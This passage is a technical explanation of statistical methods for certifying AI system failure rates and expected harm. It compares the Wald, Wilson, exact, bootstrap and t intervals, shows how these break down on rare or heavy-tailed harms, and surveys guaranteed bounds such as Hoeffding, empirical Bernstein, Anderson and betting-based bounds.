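Average coverage is the right standard for reporting many proportions spread across a wide range, such as the accuracies of 30 models in a benchmark table, when errors in either direction are about equally harmful and no decision depends on a single interval. If one interval determines whether a system passes, and underestimating its failure rate does more harm than overestimating it, the right standard is guaranteed coverage. A regulator with good data on the failure rates of past submissions could justify averaging coverage over those rates, but not over all values between 0 and 1.

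### Simulations of language-model evaluations

Recent advice to AI evaluators mostly follows the first standard. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT) when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred questions. For pass/fail results, these are Wald intervals. They drew 100 values for a model's true accuracy, uniformly between 0 and 1, and simulated 200 data sets of each size (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions) for each value. They computed intervals for each data set at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5%, and repeated the whole simulation five times.

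The Wald and bootstrap intervals covered the true accuracy too rarely. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% Wald interval covered it only 92.5% of the time, close to the average of 92.2% that Agresti and Coull had calculated. Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior came close to the nominal level at every sample size, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend either. They also show that on real results from a 20-question test of tool use, some Wald intervals extended beyond the possible range of 0 to 1 and others had zero width.

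Drawing accuracies from a uniform distribution suits a study of general benchmarks, but it barely tests rare failures. On average, only one of the 100 simulated models would fail less than 1% of the time. In additional runs with fixed accuracies, the highest was 95%, or one failure in 20. Wald also does much worse on safer models than its average coverage of 92.5% suggests. A model that fails once in 1,000 questions has a 90% chance of a perfect score on a 100-question test. The Wald interval then has zero width and misses the true failure rate, so its coverage for that model is below 10%.

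For a certifier, the two recommended methods are not equivalent. The Bayesian upper bound with a uniform prior equals the exact bound for a test with one more clean trial. It therefore requires 2,994 clean trials for a limit of one in 1,000, one fewer than the exact method and 291 more than Wilson. A certifier who uses this Bayesian bound gets almost the full guarantee, but loses much of it by replacing the uniform prior with Jeffreys' prior.

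Bowyer and colleagues also simulated questions that come in groups, such as several questions about one passage of text. A model may do well on one passage and badly on another, so its answers within a group are correlated. Wald intervals were again too narrow, even with a standard correction for grouping. Only a Bayesian model that included the grouping reached correct coverage at all sizes. Wilson and Clopper–Pearson, which assume independent questions, did not. The test favoured the Bayesian method, which assumed the same kind of grouping that had generated the data. The method still did well when the simulated accuracies came from other distributions, but those runs kept the same grouping structure.

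*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports a broader comparison, used to choose the default methods for evalstats, a software package for analysing AI evaluations. The simulations covered 15 to 100 items and used both artificial data and samples from real benchmark results. Arawjo scored each method on its worst coverage in any scenario as well as its average, which makes the comparison more relevant to a certifier. The Wilson interval performed best for a single pass/fail rate, and the package now selects it automatically. When two systems answer the same questions, Arawjo recommends an adjusted Wald interval by Bonett and Price, which had better worst-case coverage on such paired data than the Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items. On paired pass/fail data, no version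 of the bootstrap reached nominal coverage even with 100 items.

The worst result in a list of scenarios is still not a guarantee for every p, and 100 trials without a failure cannot support a limit much below 3% in any case. By default evalstats reports two-sided 95% intervals, and after those 100 trials the upper end of the Wilson interval is 3.70%, which is safe in this case because it is slightly above the exact 3.62%. But a certifier would normally want a one-sided 95% bound, which is the upper end of a two-sided 90% interval. For that bound Wilson gives 2.63%, which is too low because the exact figure is 2.95%.

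### Intervals for one-in-a-million events

Bai and Lam (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators*, studied much rarer failures, prompted by problems such as testing autonomous vehicles in simulation. They set the true rate at one in a million and simulated tests long enough to produce between five and 100 failures on average. They also simulated a different design, in which the tester continues until a set number of failures has occurred. Their table of coverage for nominal 95% two-sided intervals includes these results:

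| Failures (average, or target) | Fixed trials: Wald | Fixed trials: Wilson | Fixed trials: exact | Stop at target: Wald | Stop at target: Wilson | Stop at target: exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.0% | 96.3% | 98.0% | 95.7% | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| 10 | 92.6% | 96.3% | 97.5% | 95.5% | 93.7% | 95.0% |
| 30 | 93.1% | 94.5% | 95.5% | 95.1% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| 100 | 94.5% | 94.9% | 95.5% | 95.1% | 94.9% | 95.0% |

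Of these three methods, only the exact interval is valid, meaning that its coverage is at least the nominal level for every failure rate and sample size. Bai and Lam also derived two other valid intervals, but both are more conservative, and the paper uses them only to judge how far the Wald and Wilson intervals are from guaranteeing that coverage. The gap shrinks as the number of failures grows. But counting 30 failures does not establish that the approximation is safe because, as Bai and Lam point out, inferring from the count that the expected number is near 30 relies on an approximation of the same kind.

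The exact interval's coverage guarantee adds little width. After five failures in a fixed number of trials, n, the exact two-sided 95% interval is about 5% wider than Wilson's. All of the extra width is at the lower end, since both upper ends are about 11.7/n. With one-sided 95% bounds, the exact upper bound is 10.5/n and Wilson's is 10.3/n, a difference of about 2%. Bai and Lam recommend the exact interval to anyone who needs a guarantee and Wilson's to everyone else. Because the differences are so small, a certifier has little reason to go without the guarantee.

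Stopping a test at a target number of failures changes the exact calculation, because the number of trials is then random and the last trial is always a failure. If the fifth failure occurs on trial N, the upper bound is the ordinary exact bound for four failures in N − 1 trials. At 95% confidence this is about 9.2/N, compared with 10.5/N for five failures in a test of fixed length. The exact interval also loses almost all its excess coverage, because the number of trials can take far more values than a small count of failures can.

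In this design Wilson is safer than Wald for a certifier, although Wald appears better when judged by total two-sided coverage. With a target of five failures, the upper end of the Wald interval falls below the true rate about 4.3% of the time, when a two-sided 95% interval should allow 2.5%. Wilson's upper end does so only about 0.9% of the time, and most of its misses are at the lower end, where they are harmless.

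The design also suits safer systems less well because they need longer tests. Reaching five failures takes 5,000 trials on average if the system fails once in 1,000, and five million if it fails once in a million. A zero-failure plan of fixed length lets the safest systems finish on schedule.

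## Why do Student's t and the bootstrap fail on skewed and heavy-tailed data?

When a test only counts failures, a certifier can use the exact binomial bound and has little reason to approximate. Severity scores can follow almost any distribution, so there is no such formula for them, and testers usually turn to Student's t or the bootstrap. Both methods use the sample to estimate how far its mean may lie from the true mean. If the sample lacks the rare runs that cause most of the harm, both its mean and this estimate are too low.

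Suppose a run causes harm of 1 with probability 0.01, harm of 1,000 with probability 0.0001, and otherwise no harm. The true mean is 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.11, and the large harm accounts for ten elevenths of it. A test of 1,000 runs contains no large harm with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. A typical sample of this kind has ten runs with harm 1 and 990 with none. Its mean is 0.01 and its standard error 0.00315, so the 95% t bound is

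0.01 + 1.646 × 0.00315 = 0.015,

about a seventh of the true mean. Without a large harm, the sample would need about 95 small ones to lift the bound to 0.11, which practically never happens. The nominal miss rate is 5% and the actual one is about 90%.

If one large harm does occur, the sample mean jumps to 1.01 and the bound to 2.66, which is 24 times the true mean. The bound is therefore either far too low or far too high. With a limit of 0.05, the certifier would pass this system in nine tests out of ten, although its expected harm is more than twice the limit.

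The percentile bootstrap also gives a bound of 0.015 on the typical sample, because no resample can contain a harm of 1,000 that the original sample lacks.

Longer tests help, but not steadily:

| Trials | Expected number of large harms | Miss rate of the nominal 95% t bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 26,000 | 2.6 | 7% |
| 27,000 | 2.7 | 25% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 8% |
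| 1,000,000 | 100 | 6% |

The jump between 26,000 and 27,000 trials resembles the jumps of the Wald interval. A single large harm lifts the bound just above 0.11 in a test of 26,000 trials, but not in one of 27,000.

### No sample size is large enough for every distribution

Romano and Wolf show that such failures exist at every sample size, even when all scores lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the score is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. For any n, we can choose p small enough that the probability of a sample with only zeros, (1 − p)ⁿ, is at least 99%. For a million trials, a p of one in 100 million is small enough. When the sample has only zeros, the t and bootstrap bounds are zero, as they are after a clean pass/fail test. This is below the true mean p, so their coverage is at most 1%. The same argument works for any probability below 100% in place of 99%, so coverage can be arbitrarily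 close to zero for distributions on this range.

Learned-Miller and Thomas (2019), in *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable*, call such two-point distributions prime candidates for breaking a proposed bound.

The severity example shows that the t bound can fail even when a sample's scores vary and the true mean is not as close to zero as one in 100 million. Dividing the example's scores by 1,000 puts them between 0 and 1. The typical sample then shows ordinary variation, yet the bound is still too low by a factor of seven. Such an error can be large compared with the limit even if it is small compared with the worst possible harm.

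The problem can appear even when failures are not especially rare. Romano and Wolf simulated tests of 30 trials with a 5% failure rate. Nominal 95% intervals from the normal approximation and the percentile bootstrap covered the true rate 76% of the time. The studentized bootstrap, or bootstrap-t, resamples the t statistic instead of the mean, so it needs a standard error from each resample. It covered the true rate only 42% of the time, compared with 96% to 97% on four smoother distributions. The likely explanation is that, after one failure in 30 trials, every resample with a non-zero standard error contains at least one failure. No usable resample then has a mean below the observed 3.3%, so the interval does not extend above 3.3%. Samples with fewer than two failures make up 55% of the total.

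Such a method can still be correct in large samples for any fixed distribution with finite variance. For each such distribution F and tolerance ε, the t bound's miss rate stays below α + ε once the sample size exceeds some N(F, ε). This is called pointwise convergence. Uniform convergence would require a single N(ε) that works for all distributions in the class, and the t bound doesn't have one. In the severity example, N is about a million for a tolerance of one percentage point, and it would be about ten times larger if the large harm were ten times rarer. A certifier therefore can't tell whether her n is large enough unless she already knows how rare the worst harm is.

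The same flaw affects tests for improvement. Suppose a new version of a system reduces harm by a tiny amount p with probability 1 − p, and increases it by 1 − p with probability p. The expected change is zero. But with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, all n runs show the same small reduction, so the standard error is zero and the t-test indicates an improvement at every confidence level. With 10,000 runs and p of about one in 95,000, this happens 90% of the time.

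No formula can remove this difficulty when scores have no upper limit. If one in a million runs of a nearly harmless system were changed to cause enough harm, the mean could rise to any chosen value. A sample of 1,000 runs would contain no changed runs 99.9% of the time, so a bound that is valid for the changed system must usually be enormous for the original system too. This is the idea behind Bahadur and Savage's impossibility proof. Guaranteed bounds avoid the problem by using a known maximum score.

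Finite variance alone does not guarantee a reliable confidence bound. *Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data* (2026) recounts that every distribution with finite variance has estimators of the mean whose errors are about as well controlled as those of an average of normal data. But the size of those errors depends on the true variance, and neither the variance nor the mean can be estimated well from a sample that lacks the rare harm. For scores between 0 and 1, Romano and Wolf obtain uniform convergence for their interval by requiring the standard deviation to exceed some fixed value. A similar condition would fix the problem for Student's t. However, a system that fails once in 1,000 trials has a standard deviation of only about 0.03, and safer systems have less, so the condition tends to exclude the safest systems.

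### How fast the error shrinks

For a fixed distribution, an Edgeworth expansion, which adds correction terms to the normal curve, estimates how far the miss rate is from its target. The leading correction depends on the skewness, γ = E(X − μ)³/σ³, which is zero for symmetric data. Hesterberg gives the approximate distribution of the t statistic, T = (x̄ − μ)/(s/√n), as

P(T ≤ x) ≈ Φ(x) + γ(2x² + 1)φ(x)/(6√n),

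where Φ is the normal curve's cumulative probability and φ its height. The upper bound falls below μ when T is below −z. Putting x = −z into the formula gives

miss rate ≈ α + γ(2z² + 1)φ(z)/(6√n).

At 95% confidence, z is 1.645 and φ(z) is 0.103, so the miss rate is about 0.05 + 0.11γ/√n. *Bounds for the Sample Size to Justify Normal Approximation* (Hoglund, 1991) uses the same expansion to show that n must exceed about 121γ² to bring the error within one percentage point. Exponential data, with a skewness of 2, require 486 observations, while the severity example, with a skewness of about 100, requires 1.2 million.

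For pass/fail results with a small p, the skewness is about 1/√p, and the formula becomes

miss rate ≈ 0.05 + 0.11/√(np).

Here np is the expected number of failures. With ten expected failures, the miss rate is about 8.5%, and it takes about 120 expected failures to bring it within one percentage point of 5%. If the system fails once in 1,000 trials, reaching 120 expected failures takes about 120,000 trials, whereas an exact plan can certify a limit of one failure in 1,000 with 2,995 trials.

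These first-order figures are unreliable when large harms are few. For 1,000 trials of the severity example, the formula predicts a miss rate of 40%, less than half the true rate. It also ignores the jumps that occur because counts are whole numbers. Hoglund adds a term for these jumps but warns that a tester cannot estimate where her case falls between two of them, and so must assume the worst. On that assumption, his formula requires about 260 expected failures instead of 120.

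The rule also depends on the skewness, which the tester has to estimate. Hoglund suggests starting with a moderate sample, estimating the required n from it, and enlarging the sample until it satisfies the rule. In the severity example, the typical sample of 1,000 has a skewness of 9.9, so the rule requires about 12,000 runs. The chance that none of those 12,000 contains a large harm is 30%. If none does, the estimated skewness stays near 9.9, the sample satisfies the rule, and the t bound is 0.0115, lower than before.

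### Upper bounds meet the long tail from the wrong side

Skewness raises the miss rate of an upper bound because x̄ and s tend to rise and fall together when the data have a long upper tail. A sample with too few large values has both a low mean and a small standard deviation, so the t bound adds a small margin to the mean when a large one is needed. Hesterberg shows that the t statistic is therefore skewed in the opposite direction from the sample mean, and twice as strongly.

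The same dependence makes the lower bound conservative. A sample with too many large values has a high mean, but it also has a large standard deviation, which lowers the bound. In the severity example with 1,000 runs, the lower t bound exceeds the true mean in fewer than 0.02% of experiments, while the upper bound falls below it in 90%.

This matters for interpreting an experiment in a 2015 paper by Thomas and colleagues. They wanted to show that a new policy would earn at least a given reward, so they tested 95% lower bounds. They drew samples of 20 to 2,000 from a gamma distribution with a mean of 100 and a long upper tail. Over 100,000 trials, the bound from their concentration inequality never exceeded the true mean. The Student's t bound exceeded it much less than 5% of the time in small samples, and its error rate approached 5% as the samples grew. The error rate of BCa, a refined bootstrap,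 stayed near 5% at all sample sizes.

Student's t is conservative for a lower bound on the same gamma distribution but not for an upper bound, where the correction changes sign. The first-order formula gives miss rates of about 1.5% for the lower bound and 8.5% for the upper bound with 20 observations, and 4.7% and 5.3% with 2,000. This distribution is only mildly skewed, with a skewness of 1.4 compared with 100 in the severity example. Thomas and colleagues themselves caution that the t bound's conservatism is not a real guarantee.

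Relabelling harm as lost reward doesn't help the certifier, because the problem depends on whether the long tail and the bound lie on the same side of the mean. Relabelling turns an upper bound on harm into a lower bound on reward, but it also moves the tail to the low side, so the two are still on the same side.

Two-sided coverage can be close to nominal even when the miss rate at each end is not, because the first-order errors at the two ends cancel. By Hoglund's rules, a nominal 95% t interval for exponential data needs 90 observations to bring the total miss rate within one percentage point of 5%, but 1,144 to bring the miss rate at each end within half a point of 2.5%. A study that reports only two-sided coverage may recommend a method whose upper end misses far too often. *Evaluating Alternative One Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion* (2009) similarly identifies skewness as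 a reason good one-sided intervals for proportions are harder to construct than two-sided ones.

### What the BCa bootstrap can and cannot correct

BCa stands for "bias-corrected and accelerated". Instead of always taking the 95th percentile of the resampled means, it chooses the percentile from the data:

Φ(z₀ + (z₀ + z)/(1 − a(z₀ + z))).

The bias correction z₀ depends on the share of resampled means below the original sample mean, and is zero if that share is one half. The acceleration a measures how quickly the standard error grows as the true value rises. For a mean, the usual estimate of a is the sample skewness divided by 6√n. If both corrections are zero, BCa reduces to the percentile method. When the data have a long upper tail, both corrections are usually positive and move the bound upward.

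The shift can be large. DiCiccio and Efron (1996), in *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals*, applied BCa to a measure of variation in blood-cell counts from 20 HIV patients. With corrections of z₀ = 0.226 and a = 0.105, the 90% interval ran from the 15.7th to the 99.5th percentile of the resampled values, instead of the 5th to the 95th.

In regular problems, this reduces the coverage error from order 1/√n to order 1/n, as does the bootstrap-t. In Hesterberg's simulations with exponential data, Student's t needed about 4,800 observations for its one-sided miss rate to come within a tenth of the intended 2.5%. To meet the same standard, the percentile bootstrap needed about 2,400, a t interval with a skewness correction 220, and the bootstrap-t 101. DiCiccio and Efron add that the gains in small samples have been less striking when one assumes no particular shape for the data.

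All these corrections depend on the skewness in the sample. They work well once the sample contains enough large values to show the shape of the tail, which happens quickly with exponential data. In the typical sample from the severity example, BCa gives a bound of 0.015 or 0.016, depending on how one counts ties, and the skewness-corrected t gives 0.016, but the true mean is 0.11. These refined methods also fail on Romano and Wolf's construction, because their faster convergence is still only pointwise.

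*A More Robust t-Test* (2020) assumes that the extreme tail roughly follows a Pareto curve, in which the probability of exceeding x falls as a power of x, and uses the few largest observations to account for larger values that the sample missed. This is a reasonable fix for moderately heavy tails if catastrophes are bigger versions of ordinary accidents, but it won't help if they have a separate cause. In the typical severity sample, for example, the ten largest scores are all exactly 1, which gives no sign that a harm of 1,000 is possible.

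### Importance weights create heavy tails

A tester can produce heavy tails even when the original scores are moderate. Suppose she wants to evaluate a new policy without running it, using records of an old one. She multiplies each recorded score by an importance weight, a factor that corrects a result sampled under one distribution so that it speaks about another. Here the weight is the probability of the recorded actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the old. For a run of several steps it is a product,

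w = ∏ₜ π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ),

where aₜ is the action at step t and sₜ the situation in which the policy chose it. The weighted scores have the right mean, provided that the old policy could have produced every run the new one can.

The product grows quickly. Chandak, Shankar and Thomas (2021) point out in *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* that if the old policy gives each action a probability of about 0.1, a ten-step run can have a weight of about 10¹⁰.

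Suppose that at each of ten steps the new policy always chooses an action that the old one chose with probability 0.1, and that the result is always a harm of 1. A recorded run matches all ten choices with probability 10⁻¹⁰, in which case its weighted harm is 10¹⁰. Otherwise its weighted harm is zero. The mean is therefore 1, which is the new policy's true harm. But in a million recorded runs, there is a 99.99% chance that every weighted harm is zero, and Student's t and the bootstrap then both give an upper bound of zero for a policy that always does harm. The weighted harms follow Romano and Wolf's two-point distribution on a larger scale.

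Each token, a word or piece of a word, is a step in a language model's run, so a run may have thousands of steps. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) and *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (2026), which both study training such models on slightly outdated samples, report that small shifts per token compound into heavy-tailed weights. As a rough calculation, suppose the two models' probabilities typically differ by 10% per token, independently across 1,000 tokens, so that the logarithm of the weight is roughly normal. The mean weight is 1, but the median is about 0.007 and the variance about 22,000, so a few runs determine nearly the whole estimate.

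Practitioners often check for this with the effective sample size, (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ², which equals n when all weights are the same and approaches 1 when a single weight dominates. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), a paper on evaluating language models, warns that a high value does not show that the old data cover the region where the new policy concentrates. Suppose the new policy takes a harmful path in 10% of runs and the old one took it once in a million. The path will be absent from 10,000 recorded runs 99% of the time. When it is absent, every observed weight is 0.9 and the effective sample size is 10,000, the highest possible value, even though the data are missing a tenth of the new policy's behaviour. The only sign of the problem is that the weights average 0.9 when their true mean is 1, and the common practice of rescaling them to average 1 removes that sign.

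Capping the largest weights reduces the variance but introduces a bias. Chandak and colleagues explain that for scores that cannot be negative, cutting off the upper tail can only lower the mean. A lower bound computed from the capped values therefore remains valid, but an upper bound may not. They solve this by subtracting the maximum possible score before weighting and adding it back afterwards. The long tail then lies on the low side, where capping can only raise an upper bound. However, when the aim is to certify that harm is rare, even harmless runs now contribute large negative values, so variation in their weights widens the bound.

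### When the variance is infinite

If the old policy gives every action at least some minimum probability, the importance weights are bounded, so the variance is finite, though it may be very large. Chandak and colleagues show that for such data the error of a bootstrap interval shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. But if the bound is 10¹⁰, making this error small may take more data than anyone will collect.

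Without a ceiling on weights or scores, the variance may be infinite. For example, losses that exceed x with probability x⁻ᵃ, for x above 1 and an exponent a between 1 and 2, have a finite mean but infinite variance. The sample standard deviation s then keeps growing with the sample size instead of converging, and the error of the sample mean shrinks more slowly than usual. With a = 1.5, halving that error takes about eight times as many runs, instead of the usual four.

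When the variance is infinite, the bootstrap can fail however large the sample. Athreya (1987), in *Bootstrap of the Mean in the Infinite Variance Case*, proved that the bootstrap distribution of the suitably scaled mean remains random in the limit instead of converging to a fixed distribution. Two very large samples from the same system can therefore give quite different bounds. Knight (1989), in *On the Bootstrap of the Sample Mean in the Infinite Variance Case*, gave another proof.

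This happens because the largest loss remains a substantial part of the total however large the sample grows. A resample omits that loss with probability 37%, includes it once with probability 37%, and includes it twice or more otherwise. The spread of the resampled means therefore depends heavily on how large the biggest loss is. Hall (1990), in *Asymptotic Properties of the Bootstrap for Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, showed that the bootstrap distribution converges only if the tails are light enough for the mean to become normal, or so extreme that they hardly thin out at all. Between these cases, a few extreme values determine the result.

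One remedy is to draw resamples of m values, with m much smaller than n, and adjust the spread for the full sample size. The largest loss then seldom appears in a resample, which behaves more like a small new experiment. Cavaliere, Georgiev and Taylor (2013), in *Wild Bootstrap of the Sample Mean in the Infinite Variance Case*, note that subsampling methods of this kind are correct in the limit but give much wider intervals than the ordinary bootstrap.

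The corrected intervals are still approximate. *Addressing the Infinite Variance Problem in Fermionic Monte Carlo Simulations* (2025) applies the method to physics simulations and warns that it can be unreliable unless the sample is large enough. In one check with a target coverage of 95.4%, two of 50 points fell outside their corrected intervals. This agrees with the target, but a method that missed 10% of the time would also miss two or fewer of 50 points in about one check out of nine.

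A certifier can rule out infinite variance by capping each severity score at a fixed maximum. The bound then applies to the mean of the capped scores, so any harm scored above the maximum counts as the maximum.

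## How do the guaranteed bounds for severity scores work, and how tight are they?

A guaranteed upper bound on expected harm always depends on an assumption that cannot be confirmed from the test data, usually about the highest score a run can receive. Once a certifier has set that maximum, she can choose among several formulas that are valid at every sample size. On the same 1,000 runs, one valid formula can give a bound 13 times as high as another.

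### Why the scores need a limit

For upper bounds, the idea behind Bahadur and Savage's impossibility theorem takes only a few lines to make exact. Let F be the distribution of harm for some system, and let U be an upper bound with coverage of at least 1 − α for every distribution with a finite mean. Now imagine a second system that behaves like the first, except that with a small probability ε a run causes harm M. A test of n runs contains none of these catastrophes with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, and its results then have the same distribution as results from F. Pick any number B. However small ε is, a large enough M lifts the second system's mean above B, so for that system U may fall below B with probability at most α. Therefore

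(1 − ε)ⁿ × P_F(U < B) ≤ α,

where P_F is the probability under F. As ε shrinks to zero, this becomes P_F(U < B) ≤ α. Since B can be any number, a 95% bound must be infinite in at least 95% of samples from F, even if F describes a system that never does any harm.

Zhu and Duchi (2026) state the theorem for hypothesis tests in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*. If a test about the mean keeps its false rejection rate at or below α for every distribution, it has at most probability α of detecting that the null hypothesis is false. At α = 0.05, a certifier would do as well by ignoring the data and passing the system at random 5% of the time.

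To put an upper bound on mean harm, a certifier must know the maximum possible harm, not just the minimum. Zhu and Duchi study values that cannot be negative, such as insurance losses. This restriction gives guaranteed lower bounds on the mean, because no unseen value can lie far below the others. They suggest certifying that average spending stays within a budget, but that requires an upper bound and therefore a known maximum. If harm X cannot exceed b, then b − X cannot be negative, and subtracting a lower bound on its mean from b gives an upper bound on the mean of X. A certifier who knows b can therefore use any method that gives lower bounds for non-negative data.

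### What a cap leaves out

Some scales have a maximum by construction, such as a rating from 0 to 10. For harm without a natural maximum, the certifier can impose a cap b before the test, which splits the expected harm into two parts:

E[X] = E[min(X, b)] + E[max(X − b, 0)].

The guaranteed methods bound the capped mean, E[min(X, b)]. The data can also be used to bound how often a run exceeds the cap b, but not by how much. If none of n runs exceeds the cap, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the probability of exceeding it is about 3/n at 95% confidence.

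In the earlier severity example, the true mean is 0.11, but a typical test of 1,000 runs shows ten harms of 1 and none of the rare harms of 1,000. With a cap of 10, the tightest method described below bounds the capped mean at 0.047, and the Clopper–Pearson method bounds the share of runs above the cap at 0.37%. Each bound has 97.5% confidence, so both hold together with at least 95% confidence. A certificate that gives only the capped mean omits most of the possible harm, because if 0.37% of runs caused harm of 1,000, they would add 3.7 to the mean.

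*Gaussian-efficient nonasymptotic confidence sets for unbounded means* (2026) instead lets the cap rise with the sample size. A cap of Rₙ widens the interval by about Rₙ/n, and a "stop-loss fee" is added to account for harm above the cap. If Rₙ grows more slowly than √n but faster than the largest observations, and this added term shrinks faster than 1/√n, the interval's width approaches that of one based on the normal approximation. By Bahadur and Savage's argument, a sample alone cannot determine this term, so it has to come from an assumption about the tail.

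### Limiting the variance instead

A certifier who knows that the standard deviation is at most σ needs no maximum score. Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's, then gives the bound

U = x̄ + σ√((1 − α)/(αn)).

The guaranteed margin is 4.4σ/√n at 95% confidence, compared with 1.6σ/√n under the normal curve. It grows to 100σ/√n at 99.99%, because a single extreme score can move the sample mean far.

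Median-of-means reduces this influence. The tester divides the runs into equal blocks, averages each block, and takes the median of the averages. One catastrophe can distort only one block. By Cantelli's inequality, a block average lies two of its standard errors below μ with probability at most 1/5, and the median lies that low only if more than half the block averages do. With 39 blocks, the probability of this is below one in 10,000, so adding 12.5σ/√n to the median gives a 99.99% upper bound on μ. Seven blocks are enough for a 95% bound, but the margin of 5.3σ/√n is larger than the one from applying Cantelli's inequality directly to the average of all the runs.

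Olivier Catoni's estimator gives a smaller margin at both confidence levels. It resembles a mean, except that the influence of a score far from the centre grows only logarithmically. Its margin is close to σ√(2 ln(1/α)/n), or about 2.4σ/√n at 95% and 4.3σ/√n at 99.99%.

In the severity example σ is 10, so Catoni's bound after a typical test of 1,000 runs is about 0.78. This bound is valid and much lower than any method based on a maximum score of 1,000 can give. But to know that σ is 10, the certifier must already know how rare the large harm is. If the large harm were 30 times as common, σ would be 55 and the mean about 3, yet a test of 1,000 runs would still show no large harm 5% of the time. A limit on the variance is therefore useful mainly when it comes from engineering knowledge.

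### Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein bounds

With a known maximum b, the simplest bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality of 1963:

U = x̄ + b√(ln(1/α)/(2n)).

To derive it, apply Markov's inequality to an exponential. For any positive λ,

P(μ − x̄ ≥ t) ≤ e^(−λt) E[e^(λ(μ − x̄))].

Hoeffding showed that the expectation on the right is at most e^(λ²b²/(8n)) for every distribution on [0, b]. Choosing λ to minimize the resulting bound gives P(μ − x̄ ≥ t) ≤ e^(−2nt²/b²). Setting the right side equal to α and solving for t gives the margin.

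The weakness is in the expectation step, which allows for a variance of b²/4, the largest possible. Only a system that scores 0 half the time and b the other half varies that much. The bound gives a nearly harmless system the same margin, so showing that its mean score is below a thousandth of the maximum takes about 1.5 million runs, even if every run scores 0.

The empirical Bernstein bound of Maurer and Pontil (2009) uses the sample variance s². Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller (2021), in *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples*, give it as

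U = x̄ + √(2s² ln(2/α)/n) + 7b ln(2/α)/(3(n − 1)).

Maurer and Pontil first bound the true variance from the sample and then apply an inequality that assumes a known variance. They divide α between the two steps, so the formula contains ln(2/α). The last term covers the possibility that the sample variance is too low, the case in which Student's t fails. If every run scores zero, only that term remains. It is 8.6b/(n − 1) at 95% confidence, so about 8,600 harmless runs are enough to bound the mean severity at a thousandth of the maximum.

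In very small samples, the correction is too large for the empirical Bernstein bound to be useful. After ten harmless runs, this bound, U, is 0.96b, while Hoeffding's is 0.39b. If every run is harmless, U is lower than Hoeffding's bound only from the 52nd run onward.

### Bounding the whole distribution

Anderson's method of 1969 bounds the distribution function F(x), the share of all runs that would score x or less. With probability at least 1 − α, F(x) is no more than ε = √(ln(1/α)/(2n)) below the share observed in a sample of n runs, for every x at once. Anderson's bound is the highest mean that a distribution within this limit can have. It equals the mean of the sample after the lowest-scoring share ε of the runs is raised to the maximum score b.

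Phan and colleagues report that Anderson's bound is usually much tighter than empirical Bernstein unless the variance is tiny compared with the range. A certifier's data often have such a small variance. In the severity sample, ε is 3.9%, and Anderson's method moves that share of the runs from 0 to 1,000. Its bound is therefore about 39, practically the same as Hoeffding's, while empirical Bernstein gives 8.6.

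The band need not have the same width everywhere. At 95% confidence, no more than about 3/n of all runs would score above the highest score in the sample, so the mean is at most about

x_max + 3b/n.

A certifier can calculate this bound mentally. For the severity sample it gives 4, a tenth of Anderson's figure. It is loose on data without rare extremes because it treats every ordinary run as if it had scored x_max.

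Romano and Wolf show that no band whose shape is fixed in advance is efficient in large samples. For uniformly distributed scores, Anderson's two-sided interval is 2.4 times as wide as necessary, so it needs nearly six times as many runs to reach the same width as an efficient interval. It is too wide because the band simultaneously bounds the mean of the squared scores and every other average, when the certifier needs only one of them.

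Phan and colleagues found the first bound that is never looser than Anderson's. They choose a rule for ranking samples, such as by their mean. They then draw n random numbers between 0 and 1, sort them, and treat them as the values of F at the n sorted scores. For each set of n numbers, they find the highest mean F could have, given any sample ranked no higher than the observed one. The bound is the 1 − α quantile of these highest means.

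This is valid because the true values of F behave like one such draw, and with those values the largest mean consistent with the observed sample is always at least μ. If the bound falls below μ, the true values must therefore be in the highest fraction α of draws for a borderline sample, one whose bound equals μ. With a suitable ranking, the bound never exceeds Anderson's. This gain requires scores to have a minimum as well as a maximum.

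### Betting against high means

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas developed bounds for limited scores from a game of chance. Put the scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and ask whether the mean could be m or higher. A gambler with a starting wealth of 1 bets before each run that its score will be below m. After n runs her wealth is

Kₙ = ∏ᵢ (1 + λᵢ(m − xᵢ)), with 0 ≤ λᵢ ≤ 1/(1 − m).

The certifier's stake λᵢ may depend on earlier scores but not on xᵢ. If the true mean is m or higher, no bet is favourable, so her expected wealth never exceeds 1. By Markov's inequality, her chance of finishing with wealth of at least 1/α is at most α. She can therefore rule out m at 95% confidence (α = 0.05) if her final wealth is at least 20. Her upper bound is the lowest m above which she can rule out every value.

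The tightness of a betting bound depends on how well the gambler chooses her stakes. With the largest allowed stake, each harmless run multiplies her wealth by 1/(1 − m), so n harmless runs rule out a mean of m when (1 − m)ⁿ ≤ α, which is the Clopper–Pearson formula. But with that stake, a single run with the maximum score bankrupts her. If she stakes half as much, she survives such a run but needs about 6,000 harmless runs instead of 2,995 to rule out a mean of 0.001.

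Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2026), in *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data*, emphasise that these bounds do not need independent runs. It is enough that the expected score of the next run, given all earlier results, is still μ. The bounds therefore still hold when the tester uses early results to decide how to draw later runs, provided that the expected score doesn't change.

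### Gaffke's bound

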